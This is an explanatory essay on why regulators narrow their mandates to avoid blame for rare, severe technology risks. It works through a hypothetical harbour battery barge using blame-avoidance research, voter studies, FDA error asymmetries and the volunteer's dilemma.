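# Blame avoidance and narrow mandates: how regulators come to disown rare, severe technology risks

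## Mandates, blame and what it means to own a risk

Governments assign many of the dangers of modern technology to specialised public bodies, such as those that license medicines or certify aircraft. Each body works within a mandate, which consists of the tasks and powers it holds by law or charter and its own interpretation of them. Officials therefore often decide for themselves whether a new danger falls within their mandate. Blame avoidance means acting to reduce one's own expected blame, whether or not the action also reduces the harm. Political scientists who study it give reasons to expect officials to exclude a danger that is unlikely to materialise but would bring heavy blame if it did. Their account is most relevant to technologies that arrive faster than legislatures write laws for them, as artificial intelligence is doing now.

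Suppose that a coastal country created a Harbour Safety Office in 1974 to oversee "the storage and handling of dangerous cargo in ports". Fifty years later, an electricity company moors a barge carrying several thousand large batteries in the main harbour to store power from wind farms. A serious fire on the barge is very unlikely, but it would send toxic smoke over a town of 80,000 people. The company asks the Office whether it needs a permit, and somebody there has to decide whether batteries that never leave the harbour count as cargo.

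### Where a mandate comes from

An agency's mandate usually starts with a statute that states its purpose and lists its powers. An international organisation's mandate starts with a treaty or charter agreed by its member states. The budget then determines how many inspectors an agency can hire and in which specialisms, and legislators can decline to fund work they dislike. The agency itself does most of the interpretation of its mandate, through guidance notes, staff manuals and decisions about which complaints to pursue. Courts and ministers can often overrule its interpretation, but usually only after someone brings them the question, so a doubtful interpretation can stand for decades.

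The Harbour Safety Office's statute covers "dangerous cargo". The office's budget pays for thirty inspectors, nearly all chemists and fuel specialists. Its 1988 staff manual defines cargo as goods in transit, a definition chosen to avoid a dispute with the customs service over warehouses. Nobody considered floating batteries in 1974 or 1988.

People who draft mandates work from the cases they know, so new technology often falls where a mandate is unclear. Christopher Hood, the British scholar of public administration who did much to develop the study of blame, named this sort of gap in his first book, *The Limits of Administration*. As Page and McLean recount in *Christopher Hood* (2025), a memoir for the British Academy, he began from an imaginary "perfect administration" with clear objectives, unambiguous instructions and perfect information, and then classified real failures by how they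 departed from it. One class was "categorization limits", a failure to specify clearly what officials should be doing. Such a gap does little damage until an unclear case arises, as it does with the company's letter.

### Power, duty, capacity and expectation

Saying that the Office "is responsible" for the barge can mean several different things. A legal power is permission to act. The Office can order any vessel in port to move, including the barge. A legal duty is an obligation to act, so doing nothing is a breach. Drafters commonly use "may" for powers and "must" for duties. The Office must inspect chemical tankers every year but has no such duty toward barges.

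Capacity is the means of doing the job well. Hood sorted the tools of government into four groups, which Page and McLean list as nodality (roughly, the ability to give and receive information), authority (binding instructions), treasure (money) and organisation (a government's own staff). Legal power supplies only authority. The Office could order the barge to leave and still employ nobody who can judge whether its cooling system is sound.

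Public expectation differs in that no statute confers it. It is a belief among residents, journalists and ministers that a given body is dealing with a matter, and it need not match who actually controls what. Hood (2002), in *The Risk Game and the Blame Game*, cites a British poll from the autumn of 2000, when oil-exporting countries were limiting production and world prices were rising. Some 63 per cent of respondents put most of the blame for dearer fuel on the UK government, and far fewer put it on the exporters or the oil companies. The government set the tax on fuel but did not control the world price of oil.

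Owning a risk means being the body that the public expects to prevent or prepare for a harm, and having to answer if the harm happens. Ownership doesn't depend on whether that body has power over the risk. The director of the Office could keep all her powers and tell the local newspaper that energy installations are a matter for the electricity regulator. If readers believe her, the Office no longer owns the risk, and it faces no legal consequences. If she says instead that her staff are "looking into" the barge, the town will expect the Office to deal with it, even though the Office will still have the same thirty inspectors, who know about chemicals and fuel.

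Owning a risk motivates people partly because they can be blamed if things go wrong. In *The Blame Game*, Hood argued that blaming is not all bad, since it can help to pin down responsibility. A director whom nobody would blame for a fire has one less reason to prevent it, though she may still work hard to do so out of conscience or professional pride.

### The two parts of blame

*Blame Avoidance in Comparative Perspective*, by Hood, Jennings and Copeland, defines blame in the conventional way, as perceived avoidable harm combined with perceived responsibility at a given moment. Modern publics seldom blame an official for an earthquake itself, but Hood mentions a Chinese tradition of blaming the emperor for natural disasters, so even the line between bad luck and avoidable harm depends on what people believe.

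An official can avoid blame by disputing either that there was avoidable harm or that she was responsible for it. If the barge burns, the director can claim that the smoke did little damage or that no inspection could have prevented the fire. Or she can accept that the disaster was preventable and say that inspecting the barge was somebody else's job. Hood and colleagues call the first approach problem denial and the second responsibility denial, which includes saying that nobody was responsible, that others were, or that it is too early to tell. If problem denial succeeds, the question of responsibility does not arise.

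They expected officeholders to retreat in stages, first denying the problem and only at the end admitting responsibility. They tested this on 106 responses by four heads of government facing scandals over their own conduct (Bill Clinton, Tony Blair, Bertie Ahern in Ireland and Jean Chrétien in Canada), measuring blame by negative press coverage. The leaders tended to respond actively when blame was high, and to some extent they retreated in stages. Only personal statements had a systematic effect on the next day's coverage.

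The finding applies to regulators, but imperfectly. Hood and colleagues set delegation aside as a poor fit for scandals such as a prime minister being suspected of taking money, since the accused can hardly say that another department was responsible. A regulator can say that. After a rare and severe harm, she may have no other defence except that nobody could have foreseen it, because she cannot credibly deny that there is a problem. She can deny responsibility most easily before the harm occurs, when there are no victims to contradict her.

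### Why avoiding blame can beat earning credit

Modern research on blame avoidance starts with Weaver (1986), who argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He traced this to a negativity bias among voters, who are more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains. A politician who does equal amounts of good and harm therefore loses support overall. The tactics Weaver listed for avoiding blame include keeping an issue off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, passing the buck, and abandoning one's own position for the popular one. A politician who mainly wanted good policy, or as much credit as possible, would behave differently.

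Weaver wrote about politicians, but the director of a Harbour Safety Office never stands for election. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, argue more broadly that officeholders of any kind want to advance their careers, build up their institutional power and protect their reputations, and that blame endangers all three. They also quote Weaver's blunter statement that those who fail to avoid blame "are likely to find themselves unemployed".

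Elected politicians pass some of the asymmetry between blame and credit down to the officials who work under them. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise* reports research by Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan, who found that performance data made elected officials more willing to assign responsibility to bureaucrats, but only when the data suggested poor performance. A good year at the Office earns the director very little credit, and the imbalance is probably worse for a rare, severe risk, because years of successful prevention look like years of luck. However, Hinterleitner and Sager point out that officeholders respond to the threat they perceive, so one who feels very secure in her post may see no need to protect herself.

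### Hood's three families of strategy

Weaver listed tactics for avoiding blame. Hood (2007), in *What happens when transparency meets blame-avoidance?*, sorted such tactics into three common types, which he later developed in a book.

Presentational strategies change how people see a risk, through argument, public rhetoric or the timing of news. For example, the Office might publish a leaflet comparing the chance of a barge fire with that of a lightning strike.

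Agency strategies change who is responsible. ("Agency" here refers to who acts, not to government agencies in particular.) According to Hinterleitner and Sager, these strategies work through delegation, diffusion and postponement. The director could ask ministers to make the electricity regulator responsible for the barge, or propose a joint committee of five bodies that would report in two years.

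Policy strategies change what the organisation routinely does, so that there is less to blame anyone for. Weaver's example was indexing, in which a benefit rises automatically with inflation and no politician has to decide the amount. The Office could do the same with a fixed checklist, since an inspector who ticks every box has made no judgement of her own. Declining to offer a service is another policy strategy, because the Office cannot give barge operators bad safety advice if it gives them none.

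Hinterleitner and Sager distinguish reactive blame avoidance, when blame has already arrived, from anticipatory blame avoidance, which has two aims. The first is to lower the probability that an event reaches the political agenda and attracts blame, and they associate this aim mainly with policy strategies. The second is to be well placed if the event does attract blame, which is the purpose of agency strategies. In their model, the probability that an event goes unnoticed and the probability that it becomes blameworthy add up to one. Both probabilities concern what follows an event, so an official can reduce the chance of blame without changing the chance of the event itself.

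Drawing a mandate narrowly is chiefly an anticipatory agency strategy, because it aims to reduce the regulator's perceived responsibility before anything has gone wrong. It is also partly a policy strategy, because an Office that disclaims responsibility for the barge will not inspect it, and partly a presentational one, because the disclaimer protects the Office from blame only if people hear of it.

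Reading a mandate narrowly also takes few resources. Hinterleitner and Sager argue that such strategies require information to identify which events carry blame, and formal authority to shift responsibility despite resistance. The electricity regulator may well refuse responsibility for the barge, but a regulator can read its own statute narrowly without anyone's consent, at least until a court or a minister objects. Hinterleitner and Sager add that most resources for avoiding blame in advance diminish with use (no one can delegate every task), so officials concentrate them on the events with the largest blame risk. If that is right, narrow readings of unclear mandates should be more common for the dangers that would look worst in the press than for those that carry little blame.

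### The main difficulty

Suppose the director replies to the company that a moored battery is not cargo and that the Office has no permit to give. She may be avoiding blame. She may equally be right about the law, since a judge could well agree that goods which never travel are not cargo. She may think it reckless for fuel chemists to certify battery cooling systems. The Office may have no money for a thirty-first inspector. Or a minister who wants wind power quickly may have told her not to interfere. Her letter would read much the same in each case, and she could be acting on several of these reasons without being able to rank them herself.

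*On credit and blame*, a research note in the journal *Policy Sciences*, describes credit and blame as motives that are often observed and frequently used by analysts, but little studied and not well understood. Regulators also differ in how much pressure they face. *Risk regulation under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001) examined how six British systems of risk regulation responded to demands for openness, and found that only half had faced substantial demands of that kind. Although the study concerned transparency rather than mandates, the same caution applies here, and an analyst has to show that outside pressure existed before using it to explain an agency's conduct.

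Blame avoidance can also push officials to act. Hood recalls the ban on beef sold on the bone, which a newly elected Labour government introduced after the British crisis over mad cow disease. Ministers wanted to escape the blame that some of their Conservative predecessors had received for rash pronouncements about the safety of beef, but public opinion turned sharply against the ban as soon as it took effect. Because the same motive can produce either an unpopular ban or a refusal to get involved, anyone who uses it to explain a narrow mandate has to say beforehand why this risk should produce the refusal. For the barge, the test would be what the director would have written if she could never be blamed for a fire there, given the same statute, staff, budget and minister.

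## Why an official loses by taking on a rare and severe risk

If the director of the Harbour Safety Office takes responsibility for the battery barge, she commits herself to years of work on a fire that will probably never happen. If it does happen, reporters will come to her first. If she declines, she avoids that work and can say the fire was somebody else's responsibility. Four things push her toward declining, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

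Successful prevention is hard to see. Suppose a serious fire has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year. A director who did nothing would still get through a four-year term without a fire about 96 times in 100, and one who worked hard and halved that chance would do so about 98 times in 100. Nobody could tell the two directors apart by the results of a single term.

Voters will notice a fire, and the negativity bias that Weaver saw in them makes it count for more than years without one.

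A director may also have left office by the time her work has any effect. A cooling standard that she writes this year may prevent a fire in fifteen years, when a successor will get any credit, but she has to do the work and argue with the electricity company during her own term. Blame can also outlast a term. Hood cites a poll on Britain's railway crisis of late 2000 in which 42 per cent of respondents held the previous Conservative government "greatly to blame". The Conservatives had privatised the network but had been out of power for three years.

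Finally, people blame an owner more than a bystander. In the same railway crisis, 80 per cent of respondents in one poll said that Railtrack, the company that ran the tracks, should take the blame. A later poll found only 24 per cent blaming the Labour government. Owning a risk also leaves written evidence that the official knew about it. After the Texas blackouts of 2021, the law professor Dan Farber wrote in Legal Planet's *Three Ways of Dodging Responsibility* that officials like to say nobody could have foreseen a disaster, but that some reliable source invariably did. For example, before the New Orleans levees collapsed in 2005, the Army Corps of Engineers' own laboratory had shown that high water could undercut levees on the region's soils. A director who commissions a study of battery fires may be producing evidence that a later inquiry will use against her.

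### An illustration with numbers

The figures here are hypothetical. The director serves four years, and a fire has a 1 per cent chance each year. If she owns the risk, her work halves that chance but takes 8 units of effort, which covers staff time, favours and other work she has to drop. A fire on the barge brings her 100 units of blame if she owns the risk and 30 if she doesn't. Her expected loss is her effort plus the probability of a fire times the blame.

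- Chance of a fire during her term if she does not own the risk: 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%
- Chance of a fire during her term if she does: 1 − 0.995⁴ = 2.0%
- Expected cost of owning: 8 + (2.0% × 100) = about 10.0
- Expected cost of not owning: 3.9% × 30 = about 1.2

She is about 8.8 units worse off if she takes the barge on. If a fire would do 10,000 units of harm to the town, her taking it on would reduce the town's expected harm by about 196 units, roughly twenty times her own loss.

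She would prefer to own the risk only if the blame for not owning it exceeded about 253 units, which means the public would have to be two and a half times as angry with a regulator who had stayed out as with one who had tried and failed. If the government paid for all of her effort, the threshold would fall to about 50 units, which is still more than the 30 she expects. The table changes one assumption at a time.

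| Change to the illustration | Cost of owning | Cost of not owning | Non-owner's blame needed to reverse the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 1.2 | 253 |
| The government pays for all the effort | 2.0 | 1.2 | 50 |
| Her work removes the danger completely | 8.0 | 1.2 | 203 |
| An owner gets only 30 units of blame | 8.6 | 1.2 | 218 |
| Her term is 20 years, for the same total effort | 17.5 | 5.5 | 96 |
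| The annual chance is 10%, and she halves it to 5% | 26.5 | 10.3 | 77 |
| All blame is ten times heavier (1,000 and 300) | 27.9 | 11.8 | 707 |

In every row, she does better by declining. The effort and the extra blame for owners both deter her, and removing only one of them is not enough. If owning took no effort and owners got the same blame as everyone else, owning would halve her expected blame and she should want the barge. A legislature can change both numbers, for instance by paying for the work and naming an owner in advance.

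Rarity matters because the official has to make the effort whether or not there is a fire, but is blamed only if there is one. When the annual chance of a fire rises to 10 per cent, the blame needed to reverse her choice drops to 77, which is less than an owner would get. The effect of severity depends on who is blamed. When all blame is ten times heavier, the penalty for owning the risk grows from 8.8 units to about 16, so general public anger makes her more reluctant to take it on. Only anger at people who stayed out would persuade her to do so.

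Even over a twenty-year term, the director prefers to decline the risk, because the extra blame for owners builds up along with the benefits of prevention. The length of her term changes this only if owners and non-owners would each get 100 units of blame. In that case, a four-year director still declines (10.0 against 3.9), but a twenty-year director accepts (17.5 against 18.2).

In the illustration, the official gains nothing by taking responsibility for the risk. A larger budget or more prestige would cancel the penalty if it were worth 8.8 units to her, and agencies that seek new responsibilities presumably expect benefits like these.

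### Voters, disaster relief and preparedness

The best-known evidence that prevention earns little credit comes from American elections. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared county votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending in the three years before each one. They separated disaster relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. Their statistical model measured changes within each county over time and adjusted for national swings.

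Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief spending, but they found no reward for preparedness spending. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, and they estimated that each extra vote took about $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a margin of error that allows for a reward at most about a seventh as large as the one for relief.

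Preparedness was nevertheless a better use of money than relief. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. These are averages, and an additional dollar would probably prevent less damage, since governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

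The reason voters behaved like this is less clear. If the problem were that credit arrives after a president has left office, voters should have rewarded projects that began and ended within one term, but they didn't. If voters were short-sighted, spending just before an election should have counted for more, but it had about the same effect as earlier spending. They also didn't reward the largest and presumably most noticeable projects. They did reward money paid directly to individuals, but relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris won no detectable votes. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals, so we can't tell from the data whether voters dislike prevention or just like direct payments. Healy and Malhotra also had no measure of news coverage, so they couldn't test whether prevention fails to win votes because nobody hears of it.

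These results describe presidents, but Healy and Malhotra also interviewed officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The interviews indicated that FEMA had shifted its emphasis from preparedness to relief, partly because criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew had focused on failures to help victims. This is close to what the illustration predicts, but the evidence comes from the recollections of two people in one regional office.

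### Experiments on good and bad news

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of bad news because researchers decide at random who reads what, whereas election results cannot because counties that suffer disasters also differ in other ways. In *Are Citizens More Negative About Failing Service Delivery by Public Than Private Organizations?*, Van den Bekerom, van der Voet and Christensen (2020) described a fictitious ambulance, transport or public-order service to 2,623 Dutch citizens. Some read that a regulator had ranked it 17th out of 100 such services, some read that it ranked 83rd, and the rest saw no ranking. The poor ranking lowered ratings of the service's effectiveness by 0.60 points on a six-point scale, while the good ranking raised them by a statistically insignificant 0.08.

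The two rankings are equally far from the middle, but they may not have been equally surprising. People who expect an ambulance service to be good learn little from hearing that it came 17th. Olsen (2015), in *Citizen (Dis)satisfaction*, avoided this problem by describing the same facts in two ways. In two experiments with 3,443 Danes, he told some that 90 per cent of a hospital's patients were satisfied and others that 10 per cent were dissatisfied. The second group judged the hospital more harshly. People who had worked in a hospital reacted less strongly, so specialists may judge a regulator more fairly than the general public does.

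In the United States, *Perceptual Bias and Public Programs* (Meier, Johnson and An, 2019) found that hospitals got no credit for positive evaluations, and the result held in two replications.

*Responsibility attribution, rewards, and sanctions for public service outcomes* (Albrecht, Korac and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the question of ownership. The researchers told 2,277 people in Germany that satisfaction with street cleaning in a town had either fallen from 95 to 80 per cent or risen from 80 to 95. On a seven-point scale, support for holding the cleaning department to account after a fall averaged 4.79, compared with 4.10 for rewarding it after a rise. For the mayor, the averages were 4.31 and 3.51. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since "holding to account" is a vaguer and perhaps milder demand than a reward.

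Albrecht and colleagues also asked people how responsible each party was. For each extra point of responsibility people assigned to the department, their support for holding it to account was about 0.63 points higher. Responsibility predicted sanctions better than it predicted rewards, which fits the claim that ownership attracts more blame than credit. However, the researchers did not assign responsibility at random, and some people may have called the department more responsible because they were already annoyed with it.

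All of these experiments describe ordinary services that got somewhat better or worse. After a fire that sends toxic smoke over 80,000 people, the gap in blame between an official who had taken on the risk and one who had not could be much larger than in the German survey, or it could disappear if residents blame everyone.

### Visible and invisible errors

A regulator can make two kinds of mistake, and outsiders notice one far more easily than the other. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new medicine, can approve a bad drug or reject a good one. Carpenter and Ting call these Type I and Type II errors in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*. A patient injured by an approved drug is an identifiable person with a doctor and perhaps a lawyer. A patient who dies while a good drug is under review appears only in a statistical estimate,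 and her family may never learn that the drug existed.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter explains the FDA's conduct by its reputation. His book *Reputation and Power* starts from the idea that the agency has political reasons to protect and build its good name, according to a summary by the economist Tyler Cowen quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Regulator Status*. Such an agency has to worry most about the errors its audiences can see. When an approved drug injures people, journalists and legislators can trace the injury to a dated, signed decision, but a delay gives them no such decision to investigate. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, complained in 1974 that he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug.

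Henry Miller, a critic of the FDA, writes in *Drug Kingpin* (Issues in Science and Technology) that approving a harmful drug and keeping a useful one off the market are both bad for the public, but only the first exposes officials to attacks in the media and congressional investigations. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, also critical of the agency, gives the example of the swine flu vaccine that the FDA approved in 1976. The vaccine worked against influenza, but a small number of recipients developed temporary paralysis from Guillain-Barré syndrome, and hearings and hostile editorials followed. The feared epidemic never came, so the side effects were the only visible result of the officials' preparations.

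Both of these accounts come from people who want faster approvals, and delay does draw some criticism. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes patient groups and investors who blame the FDA for slowness. Carpenter attributes the flaws of drug review to legislation that tries to balance safety against prompt approval, not to an inept regulator. People notice a delay when an organised group has a reason to publicise it. People with a particular disease can form such a group, but residents who might one day breathe smoke from a barge have no shared diagnosis to organise around.

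Carpenter and Ting give another reason not to infer an agency's fears directly from its mistakes. In their model, a firm knows more about its product than the regulator does and chooses what to submit, so the pattern of errors depends partly on the firm's size and how long testing takes.

The FDA cannot easily escape blame for a visible error by saying that medicines are outside its mandate, but the director of the Harbour Safety Office can say this about a barge. If she issues a permit and the barge burns, her signature is on the permit, whereas she signs nothing if she replies that barges need no permit from her. The fear of blame that makes a regulator strict about products inside its mandate can therefore also make it unwilling to extend the mandate to new ones.

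### Objections

Much of this evidence concerns voters and elected politicians, and the director is neither. Hood notes that appointees do not face re-election and can sometimes turn public blame into an asset, though he adds that politicians can do this too. Many officials also stay for decades, and an agency with a reputation to protect has reason to look beyond any one director's term. But the German respondents wanted to hold the cleaning department to account more than they did the mayor, so being unelected did not protect it from public judgement. It is uncertain how much that judgement affects an official's career, because none of these experiments tested the ministers and legislators who can dismiss her.

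A second objection is that voters sometimes punish inaction or support prevention. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the federal government paid out more than $94.8 billion in relief, yet the president's party lost heavily in the next two national elections. Healy and Malhotra suggest that early coverage of the bungled response had already formed voters' opinions. In 2006, Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control with 64 per cent of the vote, and the measure's supporters cited Katrina on the ballot. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief on work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. If so, some officials are avoiding a penalty that is smaller than they think, but they will keep avoiding it until they learn that.

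Such support tends to follow a disaster, so a risk that has never caused one does not get it. The support also may not last. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed, but hardly enough to explain so large a drop.

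The strongest objection to the calculation is that many officials care about the public. In Pharmaceutical Executive's *Harvard professor Daniel Carpenter offers a piercing analysis of the FDA*, Carpenter calls it a myth that the agency is power hungry, and says its officials usually want authority when they think they can use it for public health. In the illustration, a little concern for the public is enough to change the director's decision. If she counts each unit of harm to the town as one-twentieth of a unit of her own trouble, the 196 units she would save are worth nearly 10 to her. That is more than the 8.8-unit penalty, so she takes the barge on.

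That result depends on her being confident that the danger is real and that thirty inspectors who know about chemicals and fuel could halve it. A conscientious director might well doubt that they could. She also has other such risks to consider, and at 8 units of effort each, she could take on only a few before she ran out of time for the chemical tankers that the law requires her to inspect.

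## Why several possible regulators can leave a risk with none

The director of the Harbour Safety Office is one of five officials who could deal with the battery barge. The electricity regulator licenses the company that owns it, the fire service would have to put out a fire, the environment agency has powers over toxic smoke, and the town council leases out the mooring. Having five possible regulators may not be safer than having one, because each official finds it easier to hold back when she can point to four others.

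### Buzbee's regulatory commons

In 2003 the American law professor William Buzbee named this situation the regulatory commons, adapting the "tragedy of the commons", in which herders who share a pasture each graze too many animals on it. In Buzbee's version, the commons is the opportunity to regulate, rather than the harbour or the air itself, and the regulators who share it tend to leave it unused.

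The problem arises when many regulators could have jurisdiction, none has primacy, and their jurisdictions don't match the causes and effects of the harm well. Suburban sprawl is a familiar case. Each town controls building on its own land, but the traffic and dirty air spread across a region where other bodies control the main roads and the air quality rules. The barge is similar because a decision about electricity supply puts a fire hazard in a port, and smoke from a fire would land on a town.

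Buzbee argues that people who want a regulator to act don't know which one to ask, so their demands are scattered among several. Suppose 300 worried residents each write one letter, and the letters are split evenly among the five bodies. Each body gets 60, so no director sees how worried the town is.

The regulators have their own reasons to hold back. According to Buzbee, they would get little credit for tackling a problem like this and are unlikely to be blamed for leaving things as they are. They also cannot control each other, so one may undermine another's work. For example, the Office might require the barge to carry a system that floods burning batteries with seawater, and the environment agency might then forbid the operator to drain the contaminated water into the harbour. Buzbee adds that people judge any change against the status quo, which makes new rules especially hard to adopt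 when the harm is dispersed.

In the earlier illustration, a director who had stayed out got 30 units of blame for a fire. If the public split that blame equally among five bodies, she would get 6 units. Her expected burden from staying out would fall from about 1.2 units to about 0.2, while her burden from taking on the barge would remain about 10. But angry residents might instead blame each of the five bodies in full.

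Many theories of regulation predict too much regulation, not too little. Buzbee thinks his theory is compatible with them because he expects long periods of neglect with occasional bursts of regulation, sometimes strict, after an event that the public sees as a crisis. His theory is harder to refute because both neglect and strict rules can fit it. Evidence against it would be a pattern of regulators competing to take on dispersed risks before anything had gone wrong.

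### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann had already modeled a similar problem mathematically, as a game in which one volunteer can provide something that benefits everyone, and everyone loses if nobody volunteers. He connected it to "diffusion of responsibility", the psychologists Darley and Latané's term for when several bystanders witness an emergency and each leaves it to the others.

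Suppose that n identical agencies could each deal with a risk. If at least one acts, every agency gains a benefit b. Each agency that acts loses a smaller amount, c. Each decides without knowing what the others will do. An agency on its own would therefore always act. If there are others, it should act only if it expects none of them to.

The game has n stable outcomes in which exactly one agency acts, but Diekmann (1993) notes that players usually cannot reach them without coordination. If the agencies do not coordinate, the natural prediction is an equilibrium in which each holds back with the same probability, q, and none can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The value of q follows in four steps.

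- An agency that acts gets b − c, whatever the others do.
- An agency that holds back gets b unless all n − 1 others hold back too, so on average it gets b × (1 − q^(n−1)).
- These two amounts must be equal, because otherwise every agency would choose the better option. Therefore q^(n−1) = c/b, and q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).
- The chance that all n agencies hold back is q^n, which equals (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

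The table applies the formula to two tasks, one where the burden of acting is a fifth of the benefit and one where it is four-fifths.

| Number of agencies | Chance that any one agency acts (c/b = 0.2) | Chance that nobody acts (c/b = 0.2) | Chance that nobody acts (c/b = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 64% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 76% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 78% |

Adding agencies makes complete inaction more likely, because each agency becomes less willing to act and having more agencies that might act does not make up for this. Once there are at least two agencies, the burden of acting matters more than their number. Going from two agencies to ten raises the chance that none acts on the light task from 4 to 17 per cent, but with the heavy task that chance is already 64 per cent with two agencies.

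The agencies gain nothing by waiting. Each expects b − c, which is what it would get by acting. If a minister assigned the job to one agency, that agency would be no worse off and the others would get the full benefit.

The game also shows that even a conscientious official may fail to act when someone else could. The earlier illustration ended with a director who cared enough about the town to take on the barge despite the penalty to herself. Suppose the head of the electricity regulator has the same powers, costs and conscience. The ratio of cost to benefit is then about 0.9 for each, and the chance that neither acts is roughly 80 per cent. Either would have acted if she had been the only one who could. A director who cares only about her own blame and effort would decline even if she were alone, so the number of other regulators makes no difference to her.

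Some of these results change with the rules of the game, but larger groups fail more often under at least two versions. In Diekmann's game, everyone who volunteers has to do the work. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that larger groups still fail more often when only one of the volunteers has to do it, so the risk of duplicated work doesn't fully explain why people hold back.

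Real regulators can also watch each other. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a version of the dilemma in which players see what the others do and decide how long to wait, while the delay harms everyone. This is closer to how agencies behave, since they read each other's announcements and can change their minds later. The likely failure is then a long delay, and governments have left some catastrophic risks without a responsible regulator for years.

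Agencies also differ. The electricity regulator may already employ battery engineers, so it could act with much less effort than the Office, and all five bodies might expect it to go first. Agencies can also split the work, and if sharing reduces the effort required of each quickly enough, extra agencies can make action more likely. Above all, a legislature can impose a duty to act, and a minister can often order an agency to do so. The dilemma therefore fits best where no superior is paying attention, or where the agencies answer to different superiors.

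Laboratory experiments have also generally not borne out the equilibrium's prediction that larger groups fail more often, and *Let George Do It* points out that large groups that have overcome the problem are easy to find. The percentages in the table are therefore poor forecasts of what five real agencies would do, but they do show that a group of officials can fail to act even when each would have acted alone.

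### Overlap and gaps

The law professor Jacob Gersen calls jurisdiction overlapping when two bodies both cover a risk, and underlapping when none does. Both can happen at once, as with the barge, where five bodies have some power but none takes responsibility for the risk. A legislature can close a gap in legal power by giving that power to somebody, but giving a sixth body power over the barge might only add another body that can wait for the others to act.

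The terms on which agencies share power also matter. In *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, Gersen (2014) discusses arrangements in the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, that he calls "either-or enforcement" and "mother-may-I", after the children's game in which players ask permission before each step. If the Office needed the electricity regulator's permission to inspect the barge, a lawyer could list both as responsible, but each would have a ready explanation if no inspection took place.

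Agencies can also overlap in one task and leave a gap in another. Camacho and Glicksman (2021), in *Designing Regulation Across Organizations*, divide a regulator's work into nine functions, which include funding, research, standard setting, permitting, inspection and enforcement. For example, the fire service and the environment agency might both study battery smoke while nobody sets a standard for cooling systems. Camacho and Glicksman also distinguish overlap from both centralisation and coordination, since agencies with overlapping powers may work together closely or ignore each other. They warn that people who confuse these features may choose a reform that doesn't fit the failure. A joint committee might help five agencies whose actions conflict, but it would not give them a power that none of them has.

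### Gaps that nobody intends

Officials can leave a risk without a regulator even when they aren't trying to avoid blame. In *Blind Spots, Biased Attention, and the Politics of Non-coordination*, Bach and Wegrich argue that coordination fails because organisations try to behave rationally, not because the organisations or their staff are defective. In a 2018 article with Martin Lodge in the magazine *Risk & Regulation*, they describe four biases, any of which could leave the barge unattended.

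In selective perception, officials concentrate on their unit's priorities because managers reward them for results there. The Office's inspectors are responsible for chemical tankers, so a battery that never leaves port distracts them from their targets.

In bureaucratic politics, organisations fight over territory and also refuse to accept responsibility. Bach and his co-authors say that organisations want to survive, stay independent, keep a stable budget and be popular, so they are unlikely to welcome unpopular work. This bias against unpopular work is the closest to blame avoidance.

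A regulator with a blind spot cannot see that it is missing something, often because one profession's outlook dominates. Bach and his co-authors suggest that financial regulators may have had a blind spot before the 2008 financial crisis, when they relied on banks' ability and motivation to manage their own risks. Similarly, an office full of chemists and fuel specialists might look for leaks and never ask how one overheating battery sets off the next.

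Finally, an "Achilles' heel" is a weakness that comes with a particular form of organisation. In a steep hierarchy, for instance, reports become distorted on their way up, so a junior inspector's warning about the barge might reach the director as a routine note about moorings.

Three of these biases could leave the barge without a regulator even if nobody could ever be blamed for a fire, so the absence of a regulator is weak evidence of blame avoidance. A public refusal is more informative, because a director who announces that the barge is outside her mandate must have noticed it. That rules out the simplest kind of blind spot, although she may still misjudge the danger.

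Bach and his co-authors say that gaps are much more common than overlaps. They give no count in the article, and counting would be difficult because neglected work, unlike duplicated work, leaves no records. They also doubt that any remedy is free of side effects. Requiring officials to assess the wider impact of their decisions may uncover some blind spots, but organisations can comply without changing what they do.

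### When duplication protects against failure

The opposing view is that governments need more duplication. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that backups can make an administration more reliable than any of its parts. If an inspector misses one faulty valve in ten, adding an equally accurate inspector who makes unrelated mistakes reduces the misses to one in a hundred. But two inspectors who trained from the same manual may overlook the same valve.

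Landau's argument works well for machines because a pump doesn't slow down when a spare is added, but officials might do less when they know another agency could act. In the table above, each of two agencies acts with a probability of 80 per cent. If five agencies were each that likely to act, the chance that nobody acted would be only 0.03 per cent. In Diekmann's equilibrium it is 13 per cent, because each agency's probability of acting falls to 33 per cent.

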